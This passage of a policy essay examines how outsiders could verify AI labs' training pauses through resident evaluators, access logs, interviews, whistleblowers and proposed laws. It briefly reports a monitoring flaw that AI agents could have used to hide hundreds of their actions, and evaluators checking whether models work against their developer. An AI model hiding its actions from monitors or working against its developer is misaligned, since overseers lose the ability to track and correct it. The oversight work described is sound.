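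RL is even harder to detect because it looks much like serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. That line is already hard to draw for a company that claims to have paused RL while still serving customers. Power sensors at least expose few secrets, because they can't read weights or data.

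### People inside the company

An inspector with access to the company's training records may be able to determine within minutes whether a model is finished or still in development, while sensor data can only suggest the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team, and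 compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training checkpoints and training data, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That material could show when a model's weights last changed, but Apollo's job is to find out whether models work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

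Two outside researchers were already reviewing OpenAI's monitoring system when the company announced the Astra slowdown. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, had each sent one person for the pilot review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. With a different assignment and the right to publish, the same two people might have been able to say how finished Astra was.

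The companies' main objection to wider access is that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

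Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent, since the companies choose them. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it.

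In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a general verdict on a company's safety, but six people should be enough to check whether a particular training run stopped on the day the company said it did.

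Access logs, which record who used a model, when and for what, could show inspectors that staff had been working with a supposedly unfinished model for weeks. They would also be the natural evidence for checking Anthropic's 14-day wait, because that wait depends on what researchers do with a new model, not on whether chips are in use.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff without a manager listening. METR has proposed private interviews, and Kimpson and colleagues list interviews and whistleblower programmes among the ways to detect hidden training. Both methods depend on trusting the people who speak.

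Whistleblowers can deter a bluff even if each employee is very unlikely to speak. Suppose 200 people know that a company's announced pause is false, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. In the earlier example, the company would expect to lose by bluffing if the chance of exposure was above 10%. Real employees don't decide independently, since they have the same managers and own stock in the same company.

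| Source | What it can show | What it can miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | whether a run stopped, and which checkpoint staff were using | work outside their assignment or at another site | potentially most of the company's research |
| Access logs | who used the model, when, and for what stated purpose | copies outside the logged system, and false descriptions of the work | research projects, and perhaps customers' data |
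| Private staff interviews | what the company intended, and what the records leave out | what those employees don't know or won't say | whatever the questions touch on |
| Whistleblowers | a false statement that the company is hiding | a vague statement that isn't clearly false | whatever the employee decides to reveal |

### Making access a legal duty

All of this access is voluntary, so a company can end it when the answers become inconvenient. Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five rules for American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary, lists them:

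1. Companies assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test the most advanced models.
3. Evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Development keeps pace with safeguards, and the government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching protections.

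Inspectors with these powers could answer most of the questions Astra left open. Amodei had already argued in September that resident evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether companies follow the practices they claim to, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks companies will agree more easily on a slower pace if outsiders can verify it.

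Another proposal, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers hand over weights, code and training data on request for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would test these models before release and that companies refusing to take part would face daily fines. Officials with those materials could make commitments and check training logs without relying on the company's goodwill. They would also hold secrets that many governments and criminals would like to steal.

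Mowshowitz supports Amodei's rules but worries that they are too weak. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game, and he says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He thinks resident evaluators are a partial answer, because they can compare a report with what they see.

Le Pogam, the AI founder who suspects established companies of writing rules to protect themselves, calls the regulator a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's plan would let officials block a model only under specified conditions, which offers some protection, although they would presumably also judge whether those conditions had been met.

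Other critics want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In September, Representative Ted Lieu called access for outside evaluators "a good step forward" but doubted that it would help much if companies couldn't control their models. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that he asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Amodei responds to calls for a ban or pause that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

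President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei replies that stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, questions whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. It still recommends that the government learn more about how companies use AI to build AI, and support better verification technology, because those steps would be useful even if the worst risks never appear.

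If the 60 to 90 day wait runs from the end of training, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, the law would have to define when a model is finished. If the wait for Kestrel started on 2 May, when Northmoor froze its weights, researchers could use Kestrel to improve later models from 1 July under a 60-day wait or 31 July under a 90-day one. Northmoor would have a reason to declare Kestrel finished as early as possible and call any later training a minor correction. A commitment to the weights on the declared date would reveal that they had changed, but not whether the change was minor.

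Restarting the clock after every change would push Northmoor to rely on a filter instead of retraining, much as a fixed testing window does. A better rule would let the clock continue if an inspector confirmed from the training log that the new training served only to fix a fault. The inspector would also have to test the new checkpoint for added skills, because a log can show what a company trained a model on but not everything the model learned.
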